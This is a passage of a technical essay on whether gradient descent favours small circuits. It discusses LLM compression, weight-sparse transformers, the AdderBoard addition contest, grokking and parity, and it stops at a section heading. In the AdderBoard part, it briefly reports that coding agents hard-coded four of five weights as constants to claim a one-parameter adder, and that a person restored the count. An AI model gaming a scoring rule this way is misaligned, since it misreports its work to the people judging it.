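Researchers disagree about what such results mean for large language models. Some expect these models to be highly compressible, and more so as they grow. They think extra weights mainly give gradient descent more places to look for a simple solution, as in the lottery ticket hypothesis, without necessarily making the solution bigger. In the *‘NN sparsity’ directory*, an online bibliography, the writer Gwern claims that neural networks in general have orders of magnitude more parameters than their tasks require.

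The opposing view is that a well-trained language model has little unused capacity. If a useful general algorithm needs only a small part of the network, training uses the rest for the next most useful algorithm, and so on. Any leftover weights can memorize facts, since predictions of internet text can always be improved. People who hold this view suspect that reports of extreme compression come from undertrained models or lax standards for what counts as equal performance.

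Supporters of the view that trained networks are highly compressible cite a study of image classifiers in which wider networks had a lower "effective dimensionality", roughly the number of independent directions in which changing the weights affects the loss. Critics object that the calculation used only about 100 directions in networks with at least 100,000 weights. Supporters also cite a paper in which larger language models were more compressible, but critics reply that those models had been trained in a special compressible form and predicted text much worse than ordinary ones. Finally, supporters argue that deleting single weights proves little, because a simple solution might be spread across the whole network. Critics answer that researchers have also tried removing unimportant combinations of weights.

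Larger Qwen3 models tolerated rounding better, a trend that supports the first side. But the results do not fit a simple solution of fixed size, because the largest model needs about 12 times as many bits as the smallest to stay within the 5% tolerance. The smallest needs 0.6 billion weights at 8 bits each, or 4.8 billion bits, and the largest needs 14 billion at 4 bits each, or 56 billion bits. The largest model has 23 times as many weights, and it can also do more.

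The trend may not be due to spare room. Zhou and colleagues found that rounding errors grow less as they pass through the layers of larger models. Developers also often train all the models in a family on a similar amount of text, so the smaller models get more tokens per parameter, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from that of training.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a mathematical model of the "next useful pattern" idea. In it, a network learns separate skills, called quanta, in descending order of usefulness. A few skills are needed often, but most are needed rarely. After the network has learned n skills, the part of its loss that further skills could remove is proportional to n^(−α), for some positive constant α. When data is plentiful, the size of the network limits n. The mathematical model assumes that training fills the available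 capacity, so it is not evidence that training does so.

Under a lax standard, compression can seem to succeed even when it destroys many of a model's skills. Suppose α is 0.3 and compression destroys the rarer half of the skills. The removable loss then rises by only 23% (a factor of 2^0.3), and scores on a benchmark of common skills might hardly change. The smallest Qwen3 model fits this pattern. At 3 bits, it kept 55% of its above-chance accuracy on commonsense questions but only 16% on questions that test knowledge.

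If size means the number of weights, the critics seem closer to the truth for models trained on a lot of data. Their case is weaker if size means the number of operations per input. Some language models use a "mixture of experts", in which a small router sends each token through a few of many alternative blocks of weights. *Physics of Language Models* found that a model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its weights on each token, yet an ordinary model with the same total number of weights stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge. An ordinary model uses all its weights on every token, so it can perform many operations that its stored knowledge does not require.

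### What training holds fixed

Much of this disagreement comes from treating two problems as one:

- Fixed loss: find the *smallest* network whose loss is at most some value ℓ.
- Fixed size: find the network with the *lowest loss* among those with at most N weights.

The claim that gradient descent searches for small circuits is about minimizing circuit size at a fixed loss. In practice, engineers choose the number of weights before training starts, so they use gradient descent to minimize loss at a fixed size.

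Minimizing loss at a fixed size can produce the same network as minimizing size at a fixed loss. Let L*(N) be the lowest loss that any network with N weights can reach, and suppose that L* keeps falling as N grows. Then no smaller network can match the loss of the best network with N weights, so a procedure that found this network by minimizing only loss would leave no unnecessary weights. Even if nobody could prune a language model at all, that would therefore not show that gradient descent favours small circuits.

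If L* levels off because a smaller network can already do the task, then a large network with idle or duplicated parts is as good a solution to the fixed-size problem as the smaller one. This would explain, without assuming any preference about size, why image classifiers are so compressible and why language models trained on a lot of data seem to be less so.

The tolerance matters here too. In the standard formula for how loss depends on size, which Kumar and colleagues also use, the part of the loss due to limited size is A·N^(−α), with A and α positive constants. If training solved the fixed-size problem perfectly at every size, then allowing the loss to rise by ε would give a compression gap in weights of

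gap = (1 + ε / (A·N^(−α)))^(1/α)

If α = 0.3 and the tolerance is 0.02, a model whose limited size adds 0.10 to its loss has a gap of about 1.8. For a model with ten times as many weights, limited size adds about 0.05, and the gap is about 3.1. Larger models would therefore look more compressible at a fixed tolerance even if no model wasted any weights. Both sides of the dispute could be right about their main observation.

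### Training under a limit on nonzero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead limited the number of *nonzero* weights during training. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened the limit over roughly the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

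The researchers wanted models that people could understand, so they looked for the part of each model that performs a given task. They used 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of internal units that kept the task loss below a target when every other unit was held at its average value. They measured each circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights connecting its units. The circuit for closing a string used nine connections.

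Averaged over the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those found in an ordinary dense model with the same overall loss on Python code. The pruning method may account for part of this difference, because it removes whole units rather than single connections. Nearly all the weights in a dense model are nonzero, so its circuits keep many connections that might be unnecessary. Gao and colleagues say that pruning connections directly would be better.

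The factor of 16 applies to single tasks, so it does not mean that the whole dense model could shrink 16-fold. Dense models can reuse the same units for many unrelated tasks, an arrangement called superposition. This may save space overall while making each task's circuit larger and harder to isolate. The limit on nonzero weights discourages such sharing because each unit has only a few connections. A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), explained a large fraction of the remaining weights one at a time but could not do so for dense models.

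Allowing fewer nonzero weights, out of the same total, made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights had both smaller circuits and better predictions, probably because training had more choice about where to put those weights. Sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because current hardware handles scattered nonzero weights poorly.

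This is still a fixed-size problem, with size measured in nonzero weights. The engineers ruled out large circuits, rather than gradient descent starting to favour small ones by itself, and training kept lowering the loss within that limit. Training the sparse models on more tokens improved their predictions but generally made the task circuits larger. This is hard to reconcile with the loose-minimizer reading, at least for circuits that perform a single task, because a search for small circuits should not enlarge them when given more time.

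The reachability reading fits these results somewhat better. Training reached these small circuits from a random start, so they are reachable in at least one sense, but it used a rule that deletes weights after each step whether or not the loss rises. Ordinary gradient descent has no such rule and might still be unable to reach the same circuits through small steps that each lower the loss.

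## Ten-digit addition: hand-written against trained transformers

For most tasks, nobody knows how small a circuit could be, because the only candidates are networks that somebody trained and then shrank. Ten-digit addition is simple enough that people can write a network's weights by hand and compare its size with that of the smallest networks gradient descent has produced for the task.

In early 2026 the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents to train as small a transformer as they could to add two ten-digit numbers. Claude Code's had 6,080 parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers), and Codex's had 1,644. He then opened AdderBoard, a public contest to find smaller ones.

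### The rules of AdderBoard

An entry must give the exact sum for at least 99% of 10,000 random pairs that it did not train on. It must write the answer one digit at a time, and each digit becomes part of the input for the next. It also needs at least one layer of attention, the step in which a transformer takes a weighted average of information from the positions it has read so far. The surrounding code must be generic, so that the network does all the adding.

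Size means the number of distinct parameters, so a parameter that the network uses in several places (weight sharing) counts once. Position codes, which mark each digit's position in the input, count if the network learns them but not if they follow a fixed sine-wave formula.

The contest separates networks trained by a general-purpose learning algorithm, which would also work on other tasks, from hand-coded networks, whose weights are calculated directly. A hand-coded network proves that a network of its size can add, whether or not gradient descent would find it. Coding agents helped with many entries in both categories, so "hand-written" here means only that the weights were calculated instead of trained.

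### How a hand-written adder works

Suppose the input lists the digits of each number from right to left, with a symbol after each number. Each number then takes up 11 places, so the two digits of any column sit exactly 11 places apart. A simple adder can write each digit of the answer as follows:

1. Align the digits. Position codes that repeat every 11 places give both digits of a column the same code. One part of the attention layer (a "head") looks for the code of the column to be written, and another looks for the code of the column just finished.
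2. Sum the pair. If the network represents each digit by its value, averaging the two digits gives half their sum.
3. Find the carry. Let x and y be the two digits of the finished column, z the digit written under them, c the carry into that column and c′ the carry out. Then x + y + c = z + 10c′, so x + y − z = 10c′ − c. This is 9 or 10 if the column produced a carry and 0 or −1 if it did not, so a single threshold can separate the two cases.
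4. Write the digit. Add the carry to the new pair's sum, and subtract 10 if the total is 10 or more. With t as the result, give each digit d the score 2td − d², which is highest for the d closest to t.

To add 47 and 85, the network first adds 7 and 5 and writes 2. Since 7 + 5 − 2 = 10, there is a carry, so the next column is 4 + 8 + 1 = 13 and the network writes 3. Then 4 + 8 − 3 = 9 indicates another carry, and the network writes 1 to complete 132.

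Other designs avoid carries. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a 36-parameter network that holds the whole sum as one number. Its attention weights fall by a factor of ten from each digit to the next, which gives every digit its place value. The network then subtracts the digits it has already written and picks the largest digit that still fits. This takes double-precision arithmetic, because ordinary 32-bit numbers hold only about seven decimal digits.

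### The records

In the April 2026 copy of AdderBoard, the smallest hand-written network had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. Both got every test sum right.

Smaller networks have since beaten both figures, or had already done so without being listed on the board. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a trained network with 57 parameters that makes no errors on AdderBoard's test. Among hand-written networks, the code for *TinyAdder* reports 9 parameters but describes its heavy reuse of numbers as pushing the rules. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 5-parameter design that an AI agent worked out from the rules in eight minutes. This design has two attention heads, position codes that repeat every 11 places and a carry that depends on the digits already written, so it probably works much like the four steps above.

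With these newer networks, the ratio of trained to hand-written parameters is 57 to 5, or about 11. Zarechnev gives a ratio of 1.43 because he compares his network with hand-written adders of 36 to 40 parameters. Under AdderBoard's counting rule, this underestimates the gap, because smaller hand-written networks exist.

### Who removed the parameters

The table lists some of the trained entries in order of size. "Width" is how many numbers the network uses to represent each position in the input.

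| Parameters | Accuracy | Main features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6,080 | 100% | Two layers, width 16 |
| 1,644 | 99.04% | Reads digits in pairs |
| 777 | 99.69% | One layer, width 7, same digit codes for input and output |
| 512 | 99.988% | Products of thinner matrices replace the large ones |
| 311 | 99.999% | Width 4, shared factors inside attention |
| 275 | 99.98% | Truncated version of the 311-parameter network |
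| 234 | 99.91% | Four numbers generate all the position codes |
| 122 | 99.95% | Width 3, position codes that need no parameters |
| 83 | 100% | Further sharing between attention matrices |
| 62 | 100% | Three numbers generate all ten digit codes |

From top to bottom, the parameter count falls by a factor of 98. Gradient descent made none of these cuts. For every network but one, people or coding agents fixed the number of parameters before training, and gradient descent found their values. The exception is the 275-parameter network, which someone made by cutting down a trained one.

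Gradient descent did help show what to cut. Zarechnev started from a 242-parameter network and removed 185 parameters in twelve steps, retraining each time and looking for patterns in the weights that suggested the next cut. In the 74-parameter version, one row of an attention matrix was almost entirely zeros, so he deleted it. An earlier version placed its digit codes on an ellipse whose axes differed by only 0.5%, so he replaced the ellipse with a circle and saved a parameter. Gradient descent had made those parameters nearly unnecessary, but he had to remove them himself.

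Other cuts had no such support. The matrix that carries digit information into attention and the one that produces the output were not similar in the trained network, yet when Zarechnev forced them to be the same, a new network trained well by finding a different solution. Some constraints failed in the 170-parameter network of width 6 but worked at width 5. One was using the same weights for all three normalization steps, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. The narrower network also had one attention head instead of two, so size was not the only difference. Still, people could not have found the best small design just by shrinking a larger one in a fixed order.

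Papailiopoulos notes that several participants saw accuracy drop sharply below about 800 parameters. Later designs trained with less than a tenth as many, so the drop did not mark the minimum size that gradient descent can learn, although it could easily have been mistaken for it.

### What truncation missed

The step from 311 parameters to 275 is the table's only case of post-hoc compression. It used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components ranked by strength so that the weakest can be dropped. Dropping them removed 36 parameters, or 12%, and gave a compression gap of 311/275 ≈ 1.13.

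Other people then trained networks for the same task with far fewer parameters. The 311-parameter network is 5.0 times the size of the 62-parameter network and 31 times the size of the 10-parameter network. Someone who saw only the truncation result might have concluded that the original network had few unnecessary parameters, and would have greatly overestimated the minimum size of an adder.

This is one attempt with one method, and removing individual weights might have worked better. But better pruning would not have uncovered the 62-parameter network inside the 311-parameter one, because the two differ in width, position codes and shared weights. The comparison shows that a much smaller network can do ten-digit addition, but it doesn't show how much of the larger network was unused.

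### Shared weights and hidden constants

AdderBoard's count differs from circuit size because sharing a weight between two matrices saves a parameter but no operations. In the 57-parameter network, one set of ten numbers is used in three matrices, and three numbers generate a table of twenty. If every part of the network had its own copy of the numbers it uses, including the fixed position codes, the total would be about 165.

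Parameter sharing and counting rules also reduce the reported sizes of hand-written networks. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* counts 95 nonzero weights in its network, but only 36 when it leaves out matrices that merely copy their input. By the fuller counts, the trained network is only about 1.7 times the size of the hand-written one (165 against 95). A hand-written network with fewer nonzero weights may exist, since people were competing on a different measure. Even so, much of the 6-fold or 11-fold ratio may reflect how well people share parameters rather than how many unnecessary operations gradient descent produces.

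The parameter count doesn't measure description length well either. A single parameter can hold many digits, and the architecture can contain knowledge about addition, such as position codes that repeat at the spacing between matching digits. In a later session, Ganesan's agents exploited this by turning four of the five weights into constants in the program and claiming a network with one parameter, but Ganesan restored the count to five. The investment firm Paradigm runs a similar contest that also counts fixed parameters, according to its *About the Addition Competition*. Under that rule, the ten numbers that Zarechnev froze before training would raise his count from 57 to at least 67.

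### Training data and lucky starts

Whether a small adder learns to add can depend on the random starting weights (the "seed") and on the training examples. The main difficulty is long carries, which are rare in random sums. A carry passes through a column only if the column's two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, so each extra column makes a chain of carries ten times rarer. Training only on random sums therefore provides very few cases like 9,999,999,999 + 1. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) had already dealt with this in a one-layer network for five-digit sums by adding more long carries to the training data.

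At first, Zarechnev used 30% examples with many carries and removed them once the network got more than 90% of individual digits right. Accuracy then fell, those examples came back, accuracy rose, and the cycle repeated. Only about one seed in ten succeeded with 75 parameters. He then started with a share of 80% and reduced it on a fixed schedule, regardless of accuracy. With 74 parameters, all three seeds he tried succeeded.

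Three seeds are few, but if each still had a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance of all three succeeding would have been one in a thousand. The improvement therefore seems real, but the share of carries and the schedule changed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Zarechnev lists only one working seed each for the networks with 67 and 57 parameters, which doesn't establish that those sizes train reliably. Writing as evindor, he calls the project weekend work rather than a real scientific paper.

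The trained networks learn a recognizable way to add. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, an interactive guide to Zarechnev's previous record, shows digits placed along an arc so that their height rises with their value. Attention averages the two digits of a column, the height of the average indicates their sum, and two further units detect whether that sum has reached 10. This network predicts carries by looking ahead at the input digits. Zarechnev reports that the 57-parameter version, which had to reuse more of its weights, instead passes carries through the digits it writes. Both networks start getting whole sums right quite suddenly, late in training, as do the modular-addition networks in the next section.

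### Easy to write, hard to learn

In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (2026), Ziming Liu explains why gradient descent might miss an adder that a person can easily write. In his construction, the network adds the two digits in each column, then adds a tenth of the sum one column to the right and a hundredth of the sum two columns to the right. For the tens column of 47 + 85, this gives 12 + 1.2 = 13.2. The whole part, 13, includes the carry, and a few simple units can turn it into the digit 3. Liu estimates that about ten parameters would be enough.

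He also says that the construction would be 99.5% accurate, because it fails only when a carry travels through three columns. That seems to be the accuracy for a single digit. The failure requires two neighbouring columns that each add up to 9 and a carry from the column to their right, which has a probability of about 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 0.5%. A ten-digit sum has eight places where this can happen, so nearly 4% of whole sums would be wrong and the network would fail AdderBoard's test. Looking one column further back would bring the errors well below 1% and require one more weight, so his size estimate still holds.

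The construction is hard to learn because gradient descent has to find three weights in the ratio 1:10:100, and because some units can go dead early in training. The network Liu managed to train had 181 parameters, about 18 times as many as his construction. Its first layer learned weights in roughly the right ratio. He also had to replace the usual squared-error loss, which did not work well. His network uses short convolutions instead of attention, so it wouldn't qualify for AdderBoard, but it shows, as the contest does, that being able to write a circuit down is weak evidence that training will find it.

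*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* raises similar doubts about its own 36-parameter design, whose very large output scores would probably make training unstable. These doubts are informed guesses about particular designs, and are much weaker than the proofs that gradient descent cannot efficiently learn certain other small circuits, such as parity.

### What each reading makes of the adders

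AdderBoard's trained networks range from 6 to 608 times the size of the 10-parameter record, which is far from the constant factor expected under the loose-minimizer reading. But these ratios count every parameter, and a large network might use only a few of them. The almost empty row in Zarechnev's attention matrix is the kind of slack this reading predicts, though it held just 3 of the network's 74 parameters. Truncating the 311-parameter network also did not reveal anything close to a 62-parameter one. The lack of slack is only mild evidence against the reading, because better compression might have found more.

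The reachability reading fits the history of the records better. Small adders were possible all along, but gradient descent found them only after people changed the architecture, the weight sharing and the mix of training examples. These networks were already small when training began, however, so the records are only indirect evidence about training that starts with a large network. The 10-parameter solution would be a good candidate for the more direct test described earlier, in which someone writes a small circuit into a larger network and checks whether further training keeps it.

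The no-minimizing reading is consistent with all the records, because they don't require gradient descent to favour small circuits. At each size, gradient descent only had to lower the error of the network it was given, which is the fixed-size problem from the previous section. People and coding agents compared the sizes and kept the smaller networks.

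## Modular addition: networks that simplify late in training

People made the adders in the previous section small by cutting parameters. The networks in this section seem to simplify by themselves, so they are the strongest evidence that training shrinks something. They learn addition modulo a prime, which means adding two numbers, dividing by the prime and keeping the remainder. If the prime is 113, then 70 + 50 = 120 gives 7. In experiments that Alethea Power and colleagues published in 2022, small networks soon got all their training examples right but did badly on unseen examples. Much later, their accuracy on unseen examples rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

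### The trigonometric algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network adds. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden units on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using weight decay. The network memorized the training pairs within about 1,400 epochs (passes over the training data) and generalized after about 10,000.

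The trained network represents numbers as angles. For a frequency k, the number n has the angle 2πkn/113, so numbers that differ by 113 point in the same direction. The network then adds a and b as follows:

1. Convert a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. Combine these with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, to get the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
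3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 only for the correct c.
4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table gives the scores from two of them for three possible answers to 70 + 50.

| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | Total |
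| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 15 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 1.96 |

With only the frequency k = 14, the correct answer scores highest, but only by 0.002. Adding k = 35 rules out the wrong answer 15 but leaves another, 23, with a score close to that of the correct answer. Adding a third frequency, k = 52, gives 23 a negative score and widens the correct answer's lead. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

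Nanda and colleagues found that the network built this algorithm gradually. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it relied more and more on the five frequencies, although its loss on unseen pairs hardly changed. Its accuracy on those pairs jumped only later, when the network removed the memorized answers. The sum of squared weights fell slowly while the algorithm formed and sharply during the removal.

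### Why the memorized answers lose out

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the switch to competition between two mechanisms, called circuits, in the same network. It defines a circuit's efficiency by how large its output scores (logits) are for a given weight norm. A circuit can be efficient in this sense and still have many operations.

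Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by increasing the scores of the correct answers, because the loss rewards confidence. Larger scores require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. A more efficient circuit gains more confidence for the same penalty, so training strengthens it and lets the other one shrink. According to Varma and colleagues, three conditions are enough for grokking:

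- The network can fit the training data with either a circuit that generalizes or one that memorizes.
- The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
- The network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly.

They tested these conditions in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, where gradient descent could adjust only how strongly each table affected the output. When all three conditions held, the simulation grokked. When the generalizing table was the less efficient one, the test loss never fell, and when gradient descent could learn both tables equally fast, it fell immediately.

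Memorizing becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. The trigonometric algorithm already handles any new pair, so an additional training example doesn't increase the norm it needs, but a memorizing circuit has to store something for nearly every example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the algorithm needs a squared norm of 150 to reach a certain score and that memorizing needs 0.1 per example. Memorizing then needs the smaller norm only when there are fewer than 1,500 examples. Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size. To check the reasoning, they trained networks on random labels, which a network can only memorize. As the dataset grew, these networks needed a larger norm to reach the same scores, while networks that used the trigonometric algorithm did not.

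From this crossover, Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had grokked would return to memorizing if it continued training on a dataset below the critical size. They observed this and called it ungrokking. As they gave the network smaller subsets, its final accuracy on unseen pairs dropped abruptly from very high to near zero. As they had also predicted, the strength of weight decay did not affect the dataset size at which the drop occurred, because it does not change which circuit is more efficient.

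Near the critical size, both circuits might also contribute to the final output. The theory allowed for this "semi-grokking" but did not require it. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six ended with middling accuracy on unseen pairs, including one at 83%. That is a small fraction, but few runs would have had evenly matched circuits, because efficiency varies a lot with the random starting weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents this account and counts both effects as confirmed predictions.

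Ungrokking is a problem for the idea that training favours compact algorithms for their own sake. Further training on a smaller dataset replaces the grokked network's general algorithm with memorized answers, even though that algorithm already gets every example in the dataset right. Weight norm explains this well. The effect on circuit size is less clear, because memorizing a small dataset might also take fewer operations than the trigonometric algorithm.

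The delay depends on the training setup. In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), multiplying the starting weights by a larger factor turned steady learning into grokking on the same data. Nanda and colleagues found no delay when they trained on 60% or more of the pairs. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) proposes that grokking occurs when complex solutions are easy to reach from a typical starting point and simple ones are not. This resembles the reachability reading, except that training does reach the simple solution, though slowly.

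### Which measures of complexity fall

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, estimated the networks' description length rather than their weight norm. They replaced weight matrices with products of thinner ones where this saved space, and rounded the numbers. Among the versions that changed the training loss by less than a set tolerance, they looked for the one that was smallest after ordinary file compression. The compressed size rose as networks memorized and fell as they generalized. Without regularization (weight decay or a similar constraint), the compressed size rose and stayed high, and the networks did not generalize.

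Part of the fall may come from how DeMoss and colleagues trained the networks. Besides weight decay, they used noisy weights and a penalty that pushes each matrix toward a form that thinner matrices can approximate, which their compression method relies on. When they measured complexity by rounding alone, networks trained with ordinary weight decay did not show the rise and fall on addition or subtraction. Compressing the original weights directly gave a nearly flat line. The main tolerance was also loose, since it allowed the loss to change by up to 1 when uniform guessing gives a loss of about 4.7, but the pattern also held at other tolerances.

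Other measures fall late in training. *Less is More* (2025) tracked the local dimension of a model's internal representations, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary around a given point. This dimension rose early in training, then dropped substantially only in runs that grokked. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) reports that two measures of how intricately a network divides up its possible inputs kept falling after the training loss levelled off, and reached their minimum when the network generalized.

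A more direct estimate of algorithmic complexity gives less certain results. In *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026), an estimate called BDM fell sharply when accuracy jumped, in both a 48-layer and a 2-layer network. But *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) found no meaningful correlation between BDM and learning in its own experiments. Until another method confirms the drop, it is weak evidence about description length.

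William Merrill and colleagues made the measurement closest to circuit size. According to *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), they found that the set of weights contributing to the output became sparser as grokking began. This is evidence that the working part of a network can shrink. However, the task was sparse parity, where the right answer depends on only a few of the inputs, so a network that has learned the rule can ignore most of its input weights. Modular addition differs because the answer always depends on both numbers.

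### A low norm is not a small circuit

Nanda's network is not the smallest that can do modular addition. One frequency is enough to rank the correct answer first, yet the network used five, and networks trained from four other random starts used three or four. Of the 512 hidden units in Nanda's network, 433 closely followed a single frequency, so on average more than 80 units did similar work for each frequency. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves that two hidden units are enough if each unit outputs the sine of its input. Nanda's network used a different kind of unit, so the two-unit design does not directly apply to it, but the result shows how small a network for this task can be.

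The extra frequencies make the network larger but help it produce a wide margin between the correct answer and the other answers without large weights. A theorem in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) concerns networks with one hidden layer that have the widest possible margin for a given size of weights. Each unit in such a network uses one frequency, and, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) explain in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, the units together use every frequency. For a prime of 113, that means 56 distinct frequencies. The theorem assumes units that square their inputs and a slightly different norm from the one in weight decay, so it does not describe Nanda's network exactly, but it shows that pressure for a wide margin at low norm can favour more parts.

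Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and tends to push many of them to zero. They tried three penalty strengths with three random starts each, and no network grokked. They suggest that the trigonometric algorithm needs computation spread over many units, which weight decay encourages and the L1 penalty discourages. However, the penalties may have been too strong, and other researchers have seen grokking with L1 in different settings.

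Modular addition therefore roughly supports the view that training loosely minimizes weight norm, but it does not support the same view of circuit size. Description length probably falls too, but weight decay does not minimize it, since DeMoss and colleagues got more compressible networks by adding another penalty than by using weight decay alone.

### Grokking without weight decay

If weight decay causes all of the simplification, grokking is weak evidence of what gradient descent favours by itself. Nanda and colleagues found that without regularization, networks did not grok and the trigonometric circuit did not seem to form. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, could replace weight decay. But other researchers had already seen networks grok without weight decay, and Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that gradient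 descent has another tendency that favours the same circuits.

*When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked on modular arithmetic without weight decay and finished with a larger norm than they started with. The paper presents this as evidence against Varma and colleagues. The result shows that the norm need not fall, but it compares trained networks with their random starts. Efficiency is a comparison between a generalizing circuit and a memorizing one that reaches the same loss, so the generalizing circuit could still be more efficient even when the total norm rises.

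Weight decay may also seem necessary because it helps prevent numerical errors. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), networks that classified handwritten digits started with weights 100 times their usual size. Without weight decay, numerical errors in computing the loss eventually stopped them from improving, and weight decay helped by shrinking the weights. The paper also found that networks trained without weight decay that grokked modular addition relied on a few frequencies, much as Nanda's did, but it calls these results "very superficial". *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), by contrast, found that weight decay acts as a threshold for such frequencies to form in its two-layer networks.

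Researchers still disagree about whether the norm drives grokking or merely changes along with it. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) argues that the norm determines how long generalization is delayed, but also describes contrary evidence. In one experiment, a sparse subnetwork generalized faster than a dense network with the same norm. In another, penalties that favoured sparse or low-rank weights produced grokking, and the norm often grew as the network generalized. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) finds some truth in both the view that a suitable norm allows generalization and the view that an efficient circuit comes first and then lets the norm fall.

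Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, give weight decay a more constructive role. In the networks they analyse, weight decay prevents an exact fit to the training data. If the network's way of responding to updates stays fixed, the fraction of each pattern in the data that it leaves unlearned is

Dλ / (Λ + Dλ)

where λ is the strength of weight decay, Λ is how easily training can change the output along that pattern, and D is the number of layers of weights in a simple network. The fraction is largest for the patterns that the network represents worst, and the remaining error then pushes it to represent them better. On this account, the late change is partly the construction of a better mechanism, not just the removal of unnecessary parts. The theory predicts a delay proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay), and experiments on a grid of 7,560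 combinations of the two settings agreed. But Pracher and colleagues point out that simple linear models can show the same timing, so the timing alone does not confirm their mechanism.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan show that a network can generalize without its training loss falling. In 20 runs, that loss varied by less than 8% while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. Their optimizer took steps of a fixed length regardless of the gradient's size, and they used weight decay, so these runs cannot show which solutions ordinary gradient descent tends to find without weight decay.

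If a network kept reducing the number of parts it uses after fitting its training data, that would count against the view that gradient descent does not minimize circuit size. The networks that grokked without weight decay come closest to showing this. But a network that relies on a few frequencies can still use many parts. Nanda's network, for example, spread five frequencies over more than 400 units. To test the view, researchers would need to count the units and weights that a network trained without weight decay needs before and after it generalizes.

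## Parity: a small circuit that gradient descent does not find

Parity has an even simpler circuit than addition, but the proofs that gradient descent cannot learn it efficiently depend on assumptions about how the network is trained.

### The task

The input is a string of n random bits. The network has to compute whether the bits at k hidden positions contain an odd number of ones, and it learns only from example strings with their correct answers. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) compare this to working out which k of n switches control a light bulb, when flipping any of the k always toggles the light.

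Anyone who knows the subset can compute the answer with k − 1 XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Finding the subset is also easy with linear algebra. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to the subset and 0 if not. Each example then gives one equation modulo 2. Suppose there are three positions, and the strings 110, 011 and 100 all have the answer "odd". Then s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₁ = 1, so the subset consists of positions 1 and 3.

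This method, Gaussian elimination, needs a number of examples roughly proportional to n and about n³ steps. It also needs examples with correct answers, because a few wrong ones make the equations contradict one another. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports that computer scientists believe that with noisy answers, the number of steps any method needs grows as n to a power proportional to k.

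### Why the gradient carries almost no signal

Gradient descent has trouble even with clean examples, for the following reasons:

1. Write each bit as +1 for a zero and −1 for a one. The parity of a subset is then the product of its bits.
2. The products for two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings, so their correlation is zero. A guess with nine of ten positions right is no more accurate than a coin toss.
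3. If the loss is the squared error, the gradient for a weight has two parts. One does not depend on the correct answers. The other is the average, over all strings, of the correct answer times the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Only this second part contains information about the subset.
4. That average is the correlation between the correct parity and some function of the input. Since the parities are uncorrelated with one another, no function can correlate strongly with many of them. If the rate of change is never more than 1, the squares of its correlations with all N possible parities add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 1/N.

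A typical correlation is therefore no larger than 1/√N, and distinguishing one that small from sampling noise takes about N examples. The table gives the numbers for n = 50.

| | k = 3 | k = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XOR gates needed | 2 | 9 |
| Possible subsets (N) | 19,600 | about 10.3 billion |
| Bits needed to specify the subset | 14.3 | 33.3 |
| Typical correlation, at most | 0.007 | 0.00001 |
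| Examples needed to detect it | about 20,000 | about 10 billion |

From k = 3 to k = 10, the circuit grows by seven gates and the description by 19 bits, but the search becomes about 500,000 times harder. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) derives this kind of bound and attributes the difficulty to the training method rather than the network, because the bound holds however complex the network is.

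### The lower bound and its assumptions

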